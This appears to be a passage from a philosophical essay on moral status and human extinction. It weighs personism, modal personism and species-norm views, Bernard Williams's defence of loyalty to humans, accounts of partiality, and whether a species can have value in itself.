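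Lloyd would protect the impaired woman by giving every sentient being the same status. He then has to explain why a human's toothache seems more important than a mouse's equally painful one, as Kagan says it does. He answers, as in the reply to Steinbock, that the pain harms the human in more ways. He imagines a human and a dog who each stub a toe, feel equal pain that passes quickly, and immediately forget it. These pains seem equally important to Lloyd. Kagan at first shared this intuition, but later leaned towards giving the human's pain more weight, though less confidently than in the toothache case. If Lloyd is right, the interests of persons need no extra weight.

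### The species norm and the Superchimp

Singer reads Kagan's proposal as the view that your interests count for more if typical adult members of your species are persons. He says that defenders of natural law ethics have long held this view and that it already has an extensive critical literature. This species-norm view resembles modal personism because humans who are not persons usually could have been. But it bases moral status on facts about other members of the species, while modal personism bases it on what could have happened to the individual.

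Lloyd gives a case in which modal personism differs from the view that moral status depends on what is normal for one's species. Gene editing splits Homo sapiens into A-humans and B-humans, who cannot interbreed. By an extraordinary coincidence, mutations severely impair every A-human in the next generation, along with a few of the B-humans. If "normal" means typical, the impaired A-humans have a lower status than B-humans with the same condition. Modal personism gives them the same status, because each would have been a person but for an unlikely mutation.

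The defender can reply that "normal" refers to the nature of a species, not to statistics. Ross discusses Oderberg and Megone, who follow Aristotle in defining that nature by the species' flourishing members, so that an impaired A-human still belongs to a rational kind. This makes moral status depend on sharp boundaries between species, and Ross reports Lawlor's objection about what would happen if those boundaries failed. Suppose we discovered animals that could breed with both humans and chimpanzees. By the interbreeding test, they would be the same species as us and the same species as chimpanzees, although we and chimpanzees would remain distinct. If status followed species, they would have the same status as both, so chimpanzees would have the same status as us. Whether we avoid this conclusion would then depend on which intermediate animals happened to have died out.

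McMahan devised the case of Superchimp to test the view that misfortune should be judged against the norm for an individual's species. As Ross describes the case, a newborn chimpanzee receives gene therapy and grows up with the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. Some years later, brain damage reduces him to the level of an ordinary chimpanzee, and he lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. Judged by the norms for their species, Superchimp ends up in a good state, while a ten-year-old child with the same injury ends up in a tragic one. McMahan thinks this difference is arbitrary, because both started with the same capacities and were reduced to the same level.

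We can also use the example to test views about moral status. The species-norm view gives Superchimp the same status as any other chimpanzee after the injury, and also before it, unless the view's defenders add that being a person is also enough for full status. Modal personism treats the injured Superchimp like the injured child, since both would still have been persons without the damage.

Eva Kittay defends the species norm by imagining a man whom a drug has made as fast as a cougar. If he loses that speed, he can still live well and can enter races again, but a cougar that loses it can no longer hunt. She concludes that we need to know an individual's species to see how bad a loss is. Ross answers that the loss depends on the animal's abilities and surroundings, since a cougar in a zoo would lose far less than one of the same species in the wild. Kittay also says that the enhanced Superchimp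 would have been lonely before the injury, an outsider among both humans and chimpanzees, and could live a normal life after it. Ross replies with Kagan's example of a plague that stops almost all humans from ever developing into persons. Someone who had escaped the plague and then lost her reason would still have suffered a great misfortune, even if she now fitted in.

In McMahan's second version, enhanced chimpanzees come to outnumber ordinary ones. This raises the norm for the species, so the ordinary chimpanzees become unfortunate although nothing has happened to them. If moral status follows the norm, their status also rises without any change in them. Modal personism does not entirely escape this problem, because an ordinary chimpanzee could easily have been a person if the enhancement therapy was widely available. Lloyd gives the parallel case of Rover, a dog who misses a common intelligence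 treatment because of a mix-up at the vet's. If modal status comes in degrees, Rover's rises gradually as more dogs are treated. If it does not, then at some point treating one more dog suddenly raises the status of every untreated dog.

Ross adapts another of Kagan's examples, in which we discover a large population of dogs on Mars who are persons. A week later, a pathogen brought by the explorers kills all the Martian dogs. On the statistical version of the species-norm view, the status of dogs on Earth would rise with the discovery and fall with the extinction. Modal personism need not imply this, because the Martian dogs do not by themselves make it any easier for a dog on Earth to become a person. This case and the first Superchimp case therefore favour modal personism over the species norm, though neither explains why lost possibilities should matter.

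### What follows for extinction

Suppose that successors who are persons replace Homo sapiens and live lives as good as ours would have been. Personism gives their interests full weight. So does modal personism, which raises the status of some beings who are not persons but does not lower the status of anyone who is. Successors who lost their reason through injury would keep a higher status on the same grounds as injured humans. Neither view implies a loss when we compare this future with the human one. The same is true of the species-norm view, as long as typical successors are persons. Someone who thinks the human future would be better must appeal to something other than the moral status of those who live in it.

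Kagan's later theory might favour the successors. In his 2019 book, moral status rises continuously with mental capacities, though the differences among unimpaired humans are usually small enough to ignore. If the successors surpassed us in these capacities as far as we surpass dogs, it is hard to see why the scale should stop at the human level. The same amount of well-being would then count for more in their lives than in ours.

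Suppose instead that Homo sapiens survives but a virus has destroyed everyone's ability to reason. Modal personism gives the infected people a higher status than animals with similar minds, because without the virus they would still have been persons. The species-norm view implies the same only if "normal" means something other than what is now typical.

Their descendants are a harder case. On McMahan's account of identity, a child whose brain the virus damaged before she became conscious could not have been a person, whereas on Kagan's assumptions she could have been one if she had escaped infection. But if nobody is immune and there is no cure, she could have escaped only if the world had been very different, and her claim to a higher status would be correspondingly weaker.

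Giving the survivors a moral status as high as ours would not make up for the loss of persons. It would give more weight to their interests in food, company and freedom from pain, but it would not restore their plans, knowledge or ability to direct their own lives. A personist therefore has reason to prefer the world of flourishing successors, even though only the other world contains humans. A modal personist can agree even if she gives the survivors nearly the status of persons, because the successors' lives contain much more good.

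## Williams's defence of loyalty to the human species

If successors would count for as much as we do, someone who still prefers a human future needs a reason that does not depend on how much its inhabitants count. She might say that human beings are her own kind. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defends this answer in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), which he gave as a lecture at Princeton in 2002. He thinks humans have good reason to favour humans, even though humans have no special cosmic importance. This is a version of the partiality claim, the view that we have agent-relative reasons to favour our own species.

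### Importance without a cosmic scale

Renaissance writers on human nature mostly assumed that human beings have some definite measure of cosmic importance. Petrarch and his followers thought it was high. Luther thought that human beings were wretched sinners, but also that their condition was a central concern of God's. Williams, whose distinction Finneron-Burns borrows, suspects that Bertrand Russell made the same assumption when he dwelt on the size of the universe and the shortness of human life, as if these showed that we have very little cosmic importance. Williams calls this a muddle, because if there is no cosmic point of view, there is no test of cosmic significance for us to fail.

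What we do can still be important from our own point of view. Some critics complain that anyone who favours humans must think humans are more important in an absolute sense. Williams replies that they need only think humans are "more important to us".

1. There is no cosmic point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant from it.
2. From our own point of view, human beings matter more to us than other creatures do.
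3. "It's a human being" therefore works as a reason for us, without support from any further fact about what humans can do.
4. Personists want to replace this reason with reasons based on self-awareness, rationality and similar capacities. If they say that we value these capacities, the reply is that we value human beings too.
5. If they say that it is simply better for the world to contain such capacities, they rely on the cosmic importance that does not exist.
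6. So personism has no better foundation than loyalty to human beings.

### "It's a human being" as a reason

Williams uses the example of a burning building to show that being human works as a reason. If we hear that there are human beings inside, we send all the help we can without asking what they are like. One objection, from the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, is that we would not do this for someone in a permanent vegetative state. Williams can accept that, since a reason need not outweigh everything else. A bigger difficulty is that almost all humans are persons, so people who cared only about persons would send help too.

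Humans who are not persons make a better test. Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist who published a critique of Williams in 2010, thinks our practices show that we care about personhood, because doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients with severe brain damage. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by citing other practices, including the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we do not eat our dead. A corpse cannot reason or suffer, so personism seems unable to explain why we treat it differently from a dead cow. But we would presumably not eat a dead Superman either, and he isn't human, so perhaps we respect a corpse because of the person who has died. That does not explain why we also bury infants who die before they become persons, so Diamond's example keeps some of its force.

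Williams thinks that "it's a human being" differs from the reasons racists and sexists give. As Kagan also notes, racists and sexists usually rely on false claims about intelligence or character, not on race or sex alone. People who favour humans do not usually look for such support. They know that only humans have literature and advanced technology, but it is hard to see what that has to do with eating other animals and not humans. It also does not explain why we may poison insects, whose variety Williams finds as amazing as anything in evolution.

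Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident of history. Racists could have treated race as a reason that needs no support, and humanists could have invented bad arguments, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, not how they had to work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer the charge of prejudice. Lang's Pure Racists also give skin colour as a reason without supporting it, and Williams grants that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference.

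### Whether value has to be cosmic

Savulescu also denies that personists need a cosmic scale. He says that pain is bad, and that its badness gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Williams rejected reasons of this kind. He held that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motivations they already have, including their loyalties, emotions and projects. Savulescu answers that, on this theory, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau thinks this overlooks how far deliberation and imagination can change what someone cares about. Patrone (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, and claims that there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist.

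Grau's other reply does not depend on any theory of reasons. If some things give us reasons whether or not we care about them, being human could be one of them. Savulescu would have to show that rationality and self-awareness give us such reasons and that being human does not. Grau finds no argument for this in Savulescu's critique.

Personists can give a simpler answer. As the teaching notes observe, people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. According to a 2010 review in The New York Review of Books, Singer does not believe that the universe has a point of view, and uses the phrase as a metaphor for our ability to care impartially about all sentient beings. Even if only humans can judge that a pig's pain is bad, their judgement is about the pig. A personist can therefore say that when she thinks carefully about what she values, she finds reasons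 to care about persons and none to care about species. She no longer needs to claim that personhood is "simply better".

Williams would reply that most of us value human beings as well. Someone who values sentience and rationality but not human beings as such can agree, and add that we might stop if we thought harder about it. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against her. Williams can only point out that her values have no firmer foundation than his. So someone who feels loyal to human beings need not apologise for lacking a cosmic justification, but someone who doesn't feel that loyalty has made no mistake.

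### The observer who takes on all suffering

Singer is a utilitarian and does not rest his case on the value of personhood, so Williams turns to the ideal observer, a device that many utilitarians use to explain why all suffering counts equally. This imagined observer knows everything, has no favourites, and takes on all the suffering in the world as if it were equally close to him. Our own sympathies weaken with distance, and thinking about the observer is meant to correct them.

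Williams first asks how the observer's view bears on what we should do. Much of the suffering the observer takes on comes from animals that harm other animals, so it seems we should start policing nature. Utilitarians reply that we have better uses for our time and energy. Williams finds this unconvincing, and thinks they are rationalizing a more basic reaction, that policing nature is a crazy idea.

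Williams thinks that taking on every creature's suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on the experience would annihilate the planet. He concludes from this that we should give up the observer as a guide, and that our inability to care equally about all suffering is "a condition of our existence and our sanity" rather than a prejudice. He still thinks we have reason to extend our sympathy to other animals, because doing so is already a human disposition, as the word "humane" suggests.

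Savulescu and Singer, who replied to Williams in 2009, object that the observer would take on all happiness too, so he would want to end the world only if the suffering outweighed the happiness. Singer says that only an extreme pessimist would assume it did. Grau answers that pleasure would be little consolation to someone who felt all the world's pain. He compares the case to a scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a world of happy people if he had to torture one small child to death to do it, and Alyosha says he would not.

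But Alyosha is refusing to torture a child. He does not say we should destroy any world in which a child has suffered, and doing so would kill all the other children. Grau grants that choosing not to create a world differs in important ways from destroying one.

The observer's torment is also a poor guide to value. If a nurse felt all the pain on her ward and wished everyone there dead, we would not conclude that her patients' lives were not worth living. Williams makes a strong case that nobody could live feeling every pain in the world, as the observer does, but equal consideration of interests does not require this. In Singer's example of a man and a pig with one dose of painkiller between them, we only need to compare their pain.

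### The well-meaning aliens

At the end of the essay, Williams imagines intelligent aliens who, unlike the animals we now live with, can argue with us. If they simply wanted to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we would defend ourselves as we would against a tiger. Benevolent aliens are harder to deal with. Some are unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and want to live with us rather closely. Others are reasonable, moderately good-looking, and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

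Williams expects humans to divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would organize under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", where "humanity" means human beings and their way of life. He regards this as an ethical appeal, based on the concept of loyalty to one's species or identity with it. He says that we already use this concept whenever we give someone special consideration for being human, but that we have not needed to spell it out because no other species on Earth can reflect on such loyalty or act on it.

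The collaborators would appeal to moral principles they share with the aliens. Williams allows that such principles may exist. They might support only a non-aggression pact between species that live apart, but if the two species had to live together, the principles might require us to give up our prejudices.

Williams then adds that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, might decide that we cannot be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He does not say that the aliens would have to think this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But if the collaborators were reluctant, he does not see how they could be sure that their reluctance was not one more self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

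Singer answers that he is on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing us. But he says that if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the instinct to side with our own species. Savulescu compares our position to that of a deaf person whom someone tries to kill for the sake of a better world. He thinks resistance could be justified because self-interest can give us reasons apart from morality. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether people who believe in universal moral principles could justify resistance by those principles.

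Universal moralists who are not utilitarians can justify human resistance by holding that persons of any species have a right not to be killed for the general good. We can test whether this right or species loyalty better explains our reaction by reversing the roles, so that wise, well-meaning humans decide that a planet of quarrelsome aliens will never improve and set out to remove them. Most of us would surely think the aliens were entitled to fight back, and many of us would think that a decent human should help them. Williams could say that the aliens would be acting out of loyalty to their own species, but that would not explain why a human should take their side. The right not to be killed for the general good explains our reactions to both cases.

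The example of aliens who want to change us without killing anyone supports Williams better, and Grau complains that Savulescu seems to see nothing wrong with their plan. But we can object to this plan too without appealing to species, because it would be wrong for anyone, human or alien, to alter people's minds and cultures without their consent.

### The comparison with ethnic loyalty

Williams compares the resisters to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to dominate or assimilate it. One of his examples is Basque separatism. He says Basque separatists act on loyalty to their people, which is an ethical concept even though "Basque" is not.

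The comparison makes species loyalty easier to understand, but white supremacists are also loyal to a group. Williams acknowledges that lies, coercive rhetoric and violence often accompany such movements. He also notes that many people with critical views approve of group loyalty, up to a point, in subordinate groups but oppose it in dominant ones. He does not try to explain why, but one plausible explanation is that a weak group needs loyalty to protect its members from injustice, while a dominant group uses it to keep unfair advantages. If so, the story of the aliens may make us sympathize with species loyalty because we are the weaker side in it, whereas we are by far the dominant group in our dealings with other animals.

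Williams has a reply to the comparison with racism, as far as animals are concerned. The only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they cannot ask for a justification or understand one. Black people can speak for themselves, so a white man who thinks this is the only question about them is already prejudiced. But the reply works only as long as no other species can speak for itself, and Williams agrees that the aliens would raise a new sort of question. Successors who were persons could ask why we had preferred a future without them. If our only answer was that they were not human, it would be much closer to the racist's answer than anything we now say about animals.

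In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former doctoral supervisor, McMahan argues that Williams's kind of loyalty justifies very little. Special relations strengthen our reasons to benefit and protect people, but they do not much affect our reasons not to kill them. A mother has far more reason to help her own child than a stranger, but her reason not to kill the stranger is not substantially weaker. McMahan also says that the partiality a relation permits depends on how significant the relation is. He does not think he has significantly more reason, as an individual, to help a stranger from his own country than one from abroad. He places shared species, along with shared race, at the opposite end of the scale of significance from parenthood.

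McMahan takes Williams to be defending meat-eating, and thinks the defence fails. He recalls that Williams was always disparaging about vegetarians in conversation, but in the essay Williams concedes that opponents of speciesism quite often have a point about particular policies towards animals. Grau, who finds the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling, claims only that being human can matter morally, and does not try to settle when it matters or how much. This modest claim is compatible with most of what McMahan says, but it does not help someone decide how much we should sacrifice for a human future.

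### Whether the loyalty is to Homo sapiens

Savulescu repeatedly objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on who can interbreed or on genetic structure. He imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not be very bothered, and he takes this to show that species cannot matter to us. Grau agrees about the reaction but rejects the conclusion. He says that what matters to us is the everyday concept of a human being, which people had long before they knew about genes and which would cover both halves of the population.

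This answers the objection but changes the object of the loyalty. Williams writes that "human being" means an animal belonging to our species. The silicon people would not belong to Homo sapiens if they shared no ancestors with us. If we still thought of them as our own kind, because they had grown up, worked and raised families among us, our loyalty would be to those who share our way of life. Some successors might also share that way of life, so a defender of loyalty could not say in advance that it favours Homo sapiens over them.

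### Whether loyalty requires us to keep the species going

Williams says little about extinction apart from the aliens' plan to remove us. He does endorse Nietzsche's story of clever creatures on a distant planet who invented knowledge and then died, after which it was as though nothing had happened. Anything more has to be inferred from his view.

Williams's rejection of cosmic importance counts against the species-value claim as much as against personism. If it is not simply better for the world to contain persons, it is not simply better for it to contain Homo sapiens either. Loyalty gives only an agent-relative reason, which an alien astronomer who watched us die out would not have. She might regret the deaths and the loss of the lives that people would have led, but she could regret the end of any other persons in the same way. If flourishing successors replaced us, loyalty to humans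 would give her no reason to think the change a loss.

The reason can still concern a future that none of us will see. A woman can care what happens to her grandchildren after she dies, and people alive now can care whether there will be humans in a thousand years, even if nobody would be left to mind their absence.

The claim that loyalty requires us to keep the species going needs further argument. The aliens who would remove us threaten living humans, who all have reason to resist, whatever they think of their species. No one is threatened if people simply choose, over several generations, not to have children. Loyalty to existing humans would then require us to care for the last of them as they grew old, but not to create more, just as loyalty to one's friends does not require making new ones.

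Loyalty to the species would give us a reason to continue it only if the loyalty were to a group that outlasts its members. The comparison with the Basques allows for this, because a people that defends its identity usually wants to exist in the next century, not only good treatment for its living members. But few of us think that a Basque woman does wrong if she has no children, or if she raises her children to speak only Spanish. By the same standard, species loyalty could give us reason to hope for human descendants and to help those who want to raise them, but it would not give anyone a duty to have children.

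Loyalty to our species also allows us to welcome non-human successors. If humans were dying out and nobody could prevent it, hoping that the Earth stayed empty afterwards would protect no one. A loyal human could be glad of successors, as the last member of a family can be glad that another family will live in the house. Loyalty would also allow successors to live alongside us, since Williams considers a pact under which humans and aliens coexist at a distance.

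A conflict arises only if we have to choose between a human future and the successors'. Savulescu, as Grau quotes him, says we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". Loyalty gives humans some reason to refuse, and if the two futures were equally good and neither harmed anyone, it could settle the choice for us. If the successors' lives would be much better, the choice depends on how strong the loyalty is, and McMahan thinks it is weak. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* similarly concludes that partiality for humanity, even if defensible, can at most set limits on enhancing human beings.

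## Other grounds for favouring humans: partiality and human nature

Williams treats loyalty to human beings as a reason that needs no further justification, and he does not say how much it can justify. Other philosophers have tried to explain why partiality is reasonable in ordinary cases, such as a father's partiality to his daughter. If one of their explanations extends to the whole species, we should also be able to use it to judge how strong our reason to favour humans is.

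### Three accounts of reasonable partiality

Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, separates the partiality that morality permits from the partiality it requires. A woman may give her friend two units of happiness instead of giving a stranger five, though she would do nothing wrong by helping the stranger. But a father who will not put his own child first wrongs the child. Lange lists relationships that might create duties of partiality, starting with children and parents and ending with compatriots "or even members of the same species". Whether species membership belongs on the list depends on what justifies partiality.

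The first account justifies partiality by appeal to the projects that give a person's life meaning. Williams pioneered this view too. It gives people who devote their lives to humanity's future a reason to favour that future, but most people have no such project. Lange also reports the objection that projects cannot explain duties. A drummer may practise when he could be doing more good elsewhere, but he has no duty to keep drumming and may sell the drums.

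The second account appeals to the value of personal relationships. It explains partiality to friends and family well, but nobody has a personal relationship with all eight billion people. A defender of partiality to humanity would have to say that belonging to the same group is enough to justify partiality, and then explain why belonging to the same race is not.

Keller (2013), in *Partiality*, rejects both accounts and defends a third, in which the reason for partiality comes from the value of the individual herself. As Lange explains it, the relationship is only a background condition that makes her value a reason for me in particular. A stranger in another country has this value, but so does any person, human or not, so we still need a background condition that picks out humans. Kieran Setiya argues in *Other People* (2023) that personal acquaintance has a role in love and in concern for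 individuals as such, but it can't be the condition we need, because we are not acquainted with most living humans or any future ones. *Justifying Partiality* argues that all three accounts are partly right, but combining them still doesn't supply a connection between strangers.

### Unborn descendants

Family ties extend beyond the people we know, since people care about grandchildren they may never meet. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, uses kinship to defend caring less about people the later they live. On his account, our children have the strongest claim to our partiality, our grandchildren have a weaker one, and the claim weakens further with each generation. By kinship he means whatever relationships within a family give its members reasons to be partial to one another, so he leaves open whether biology matters.

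Only the extra concern we owe our own fades as descendants become more remote, not the concern we owe everyone, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. Mogensen illustrates this with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year. At that rate, one unit of welfare for somebody alive now would count for as much as about 1,710 units for our descendants 500 years from now. We could justify this only if we also put one of our own ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which he thinks would take an excessive degree of clan loyalty.

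Most future humans are unrelated strangers to any one person, but Mogensen suggests that none are strangers to humanity acting together. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and an unrelated third person are drowning, and the two mothers can save two of the three, but only if they cooperate. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the third person, yet together they have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, everyone now alive may together have reason to favour the next generation, because all its members will be our children.

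Mogensen admits he has only sketched this idea. It is unclear whether all living people form the sort of group that can have reasons, and such a group is not anyone's parent. He also thinks it is morally arbitrary that there are no strangers. We might have discovered humans on other planets, and we may not discount our descendants more steeply than we would have discounted those people.

Even if we accept the idea, it mainly supports favouring humans who will live in the near future. We owe successors who are persons at least what we owe strangers. We owe our grandchildren much more than that, but we owe humans living thousands of years from now hardly any more. Yet if the species lasts, most of the people who could ever live would live in that remote future. Mogensen also considers a second tie, the experience of living through the same historical moment, but it gives us no reason to favour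 people in the remote future, and he thinks it is very weak even among contemporaries.

As with Williams's loyalty, favouring the humans who exist or will exist does not commit us to creating more of them. If we choose a future of successors, the humans who would otherwise have been born lose nothing, because they will never exist.

### Shared history

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu look for a tie that covers the whole species. They ask whether partiality could support bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to change human beings radically. Bioconservatives often say that human nature is valuable in itself, but struggle to explain why traits produced by blind evolution should be. Appealing to partiality avoids this problem, because they can then admit that a change would improve us and still resist it on the grounds that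 human nature is ours.

The three authors begin with two rescue cases. In the first, a burning building contains a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person, and we can save only one. They think we must save the extraterrestrial. They do not regard this as partiality towards persons, because the reason comes from the value of the extraterrestrial herself, not from our belonging to the same group. In the second, the human is a person too. Here they find it plausible that we may choose the human. Since the two victims do not differ in any quality that matters, the reason must come from a relation between the human and us.

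They propose that this relation is the biological and cultural history that humans share only with one another, not species membership by itself. We share part of our evolutionary past with chimpanzees, but only humans share the period in which our ancestors developed the capacities that make us persons.

The proposal has to meet what the paper calls the discriminatory partiality objection. A man who saves one drowning person instead of two may be justified if the one was his brother, but not if they were merely of the same race. Yet races and ethnic groups can also claim a common ancestry and culture. The paper's best answer is that human history is special because it produced persons. That distinguishes it from the history of an ethnic group, but it also makes the history's importance depend on personhood again.

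Someone can also share only the biological or only the cultural part of the history. A human baby adopted at birth by extraterrestrials would share our ancestry, while an extraterrestrial baby raised in Lisbon would share our way of life. If ancestry is what matters, the view is open to Jaquet's argument that a merely biological difference cannot justify favouring anyone. If culture matters, the extraterrestrial raised in Lisbon is one of us, and successors who inherited our culture might be too.

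Even if the proposal works, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think it yields very weak reasons. They suggest that what we owe to persons as persons might take strict priority over partiality to humanity, and they cite McMahan's remark that shared species, if it mattered, would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. Under strict priority, shared humanity could only break ties. One human could not outweigh two extraterrestrials, even though a brother can outweigh two strangers.

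The authors do not think partiality for humanity can justify forbidding much. It could not justify forbidding an enhancement that was necessary to protect persons, and Savulescu has argued elsewhere, with Ingmar Persson, that moral enhancement may be the only way to stop a small group from destroying the human race. Nor is it a reason against extending our lives, since ageing takes away abilities that we value in being human. The authors also concede that their sketch needs more defence, and that without it partiality for humanity may just be speciesism. John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, whose accounts of partiality they draw on, both doubt that partiality extends to humanity.

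### The last generations

A reason to prolong the human species may be weak for humanity in general but strong for certain people. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species belong to those who live near its end. He starts from the fact that the universe will not support life for ever, so humanity can only delay extinction, and asks what anyone gains from the delay.

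His answer builds on work by James Lenman and Scheffler. Lenman compares the prospect of imminent extinction to a couple's discovery that they cannot have the children they had planned. Scheffler argues that much of what we do matters to us only because we expect other people to go on valuing similar things after we die. A scientist near the end of the species would know that nobody would finish her work, and this would make her life worse.

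Handfield sets this out in a simple model. If there are *n* generations in all, the wellbeing of generation *i* is

*wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)*

where *pᵢ* stands for private goods, which the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *sᵢ(n)* for shared goods, which it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. Adding a generation usually raises *sᵢ* for the people who would otherwise have been last. The new last generation then suffers the same misfortune, but its members would not have existed without the delay, so they are not worse off than they would have been. Each final generation therefore has a reason to put off the end, and the delay makes no one worse off.

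Impartial reasons can instead favour extinction. Handfield assumes that it is better for people to exist if their lives are good enough, and worse if their lives are wretched enough. He expects conditions to become permanently grim eventually, because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, something similar will happen around any other star our descendants move to, and usable energy will run out. A generation in that position could rescue its own projects only by creating people who would have been better off unborn. He thinks it would then be better, impartially, for the species to end, though that generation's members may be too attached to their projects to see it. He doesn't think climate change or nuclear war would put us in this position now, since later generations might recover and flourish.

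Handfield finds no further value in the species simply lasting longer. He compares a history in which a large population exists briefly with one in which a small population lasts far longer. Each life in one history corresponds to an equally good life in the other, and he sees no reason to prefer either history.

His claim that the partial reasons are the most powerful ones is harder to accept in general. If additional good lives make the world better, as he assumes, then extinction in the near future could prevent an enormous number of them. Beckstead, Singer and Wage would say that this loss is far greater than the loss from one generation's frustrated projects. The claim is more plausible when equals replace humans, because the successors would live good lives and there would be little impartial loss.

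But reasons of partiality do not single out Homo sapiens either. Handfield says in a note that shared goods depend on cultural continuity, not biological species. If unrelated aliens produced the achievements we had hoped for from our descendants, our lives would go no better, because the aliens would not be continuing anything of ours. He treats biological and cultural extinction as the same only because he assumes that no other species will take up our culture. Nonhuman successors who did take it up and finished the scientist's work would benefit her just as human heirs would.

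### Human nature in the foundations of ethics

Setiya's *Humanism* (2018) argues, without appealing to partiality, that being human matters morally because of the place human nature has in the foundations of ethics. A severely impaired woman would then count as a human being in her own right, whether or not she could have been a person.

Setiya rejects the species-norm view, which is easy to confuse with his own because both base this woman's moral standing on her species. On the species-norm view, reason is ultimately what matters, and she has her standing because members of her species can typically reason. Membership in any other rational species would confer the same standing. If being human matters in itself, her standing doesn't depend on what is typical of her species, and members of another rational species don't gain that standing by being rational.

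Setiya might tell a rational extraterrestrial with a nature of her own that her ethics rests on her nature as ours rests on human nature, so she has reason to favour her kind and we have reason to favour ours. She could accept that, but it would explain only why humans favour humans, and would give her no reason to think that a human future was better than one containing her own people. Alternatively, he might say that human nature leads us to care about persons of other species, as our reaction to Superman suggests. She would then matter to us for her own sake, but being human would add less to how much someone matters to us.

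It also takes an argument to get from the claim that ethics is based on human nature to the claim that ethics favours humans. Human eyesight may help to determine what we mean by "red", but it doesn't follow that human things are redder than others. Similarly, human nature could determine what counts as a moral reason even if moral reasons don't favour humans.

### Regret at being replaced by equals

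Suppose that successors take our place without violence and live as well as our descendants would have. The last humans have the best grounds for regret if the successors abandon what those humans cared about. Their loss could be serious, but Handfield's model includes a very similar case, in which a new generation has good lives and spoils its predecessors' projects. He says the predecessors may have reasons of partiality to prefer that the new generation not exist, even though its existence would be impartially better. Parents who wanted grandchildren also have something to regret, whatever the successors do. For everybody else, shared history supports at most a mild preference for humans. Setiya's view could support a stronger preference in any human being, but only if human nature gives us reason to want more humans as well as to care for those who exist.

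How much this regret can justify depends on whether the successors exist yet. Lange describes an objection on behalf of outsiders, which imagines a society of three people, two of whom become close. The third now comes last whenever the other two cannot help everyone. A common reply is that friends owe each other more without owing outsiders any less. Humans could give living successors the same reply if they spent their spare money on human children, but not if they let successors die to keep the Earth for humans, because that would deny the successors what humans owe to any person. If nobody has created the successors yet, there is no one to complain, and even a weak preference could break the tie, as Williams's loyalty could.

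## Whether a biological species can be valuable in itself

Partiality can give humans a reason to prefer a human future, but an alien astronomer who watched us die out would not share that reason. If the species-value claim is true, and the existence of Homo sapiens is good in itself, she would also have a reason to prefer a human future, because our extinction would make the world worse regardless of anyone's partiality. Flourishing successors might not make up for that loss.

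Environmental philosophers have argued since the early 1970s about whether any species is valuable in itself, or has what they usually call intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* recounts that their field began by questioning the moral superiority of humans over other species. The field is therefore an awkward place to look for a defence of the human species, but it contains the most detailed philosophical case for the value of species.

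### What the value would belong to

Johnson (2003), in *Future Generations and Contemporary Ethics*, quotes Hull's remark that species evolve, split and go extinct, while classes are timeless and cannot. Since extinction can only destroy something that can end, defenders of species usually attach the value to the lineage, which can be lost for good, rather than to the kind.

The American philosopher Holmes Rolston is the best-known defender of the view that a species can be valuable in itself. Rolston (1995), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, describes a species as a living historical form that passes through individual organisms from one generation to the next. He compares species to mountains, which are real even if nobody can say exactly where one stops. The blogger philosophersbeard, in *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, argues that a species is only a taxonomic unit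 and exists less than a tree or a rock does. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that a lineage has a place, a beginning and a causal history. But a lineage can be real and still not be worth preserving. The blogger imagines our descendants slowly evolving into something else, and cannot see why it should matter whether creatures physiologically compatible with us exist in millions of years.

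### Whether a species has interests

A lineage would have a claim on us if it had interests of its own. Johnson has defended this idea since *Humanity, Holism, and Environmental Ethics* (1983), where he says that the human race has interests beyond the combined interests of individual humans. In his 2003 article he argues for it from a puzzle about future generations. Almost anything we do affects who will be conceived. A couple who stay up for the late movie, for example, will have a different child, or none. A policy that ruins the environment therefore also changes who is born, and the people born into the ruined world are no worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. If an act is wrong only when it harms particular people, we may do as we like to the distant future. Johnson finds this intolerable, and he thinks that maximizing total or average happiness leads to conclusions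 just as bad. He therefore looks for something that exists now and will still exist in the distant future, and proposes *Homo sapiens*.

*On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species* (Sandler and Crane 2006) sets out his argument in seventeen steps, which can be summarized as follows.

1. A species is an individual, located in space and time, and it is alive.
2. Anything alive has an interest in whatever helps it to function well as the thing it is.
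3. So Homo sapiens has interests, which do not reduce to those of individual humans.
4. A virtuous person would care about these interests, so they count morally.
5. Future generations are future parts of Homo sapiens, so we should care about them as well.

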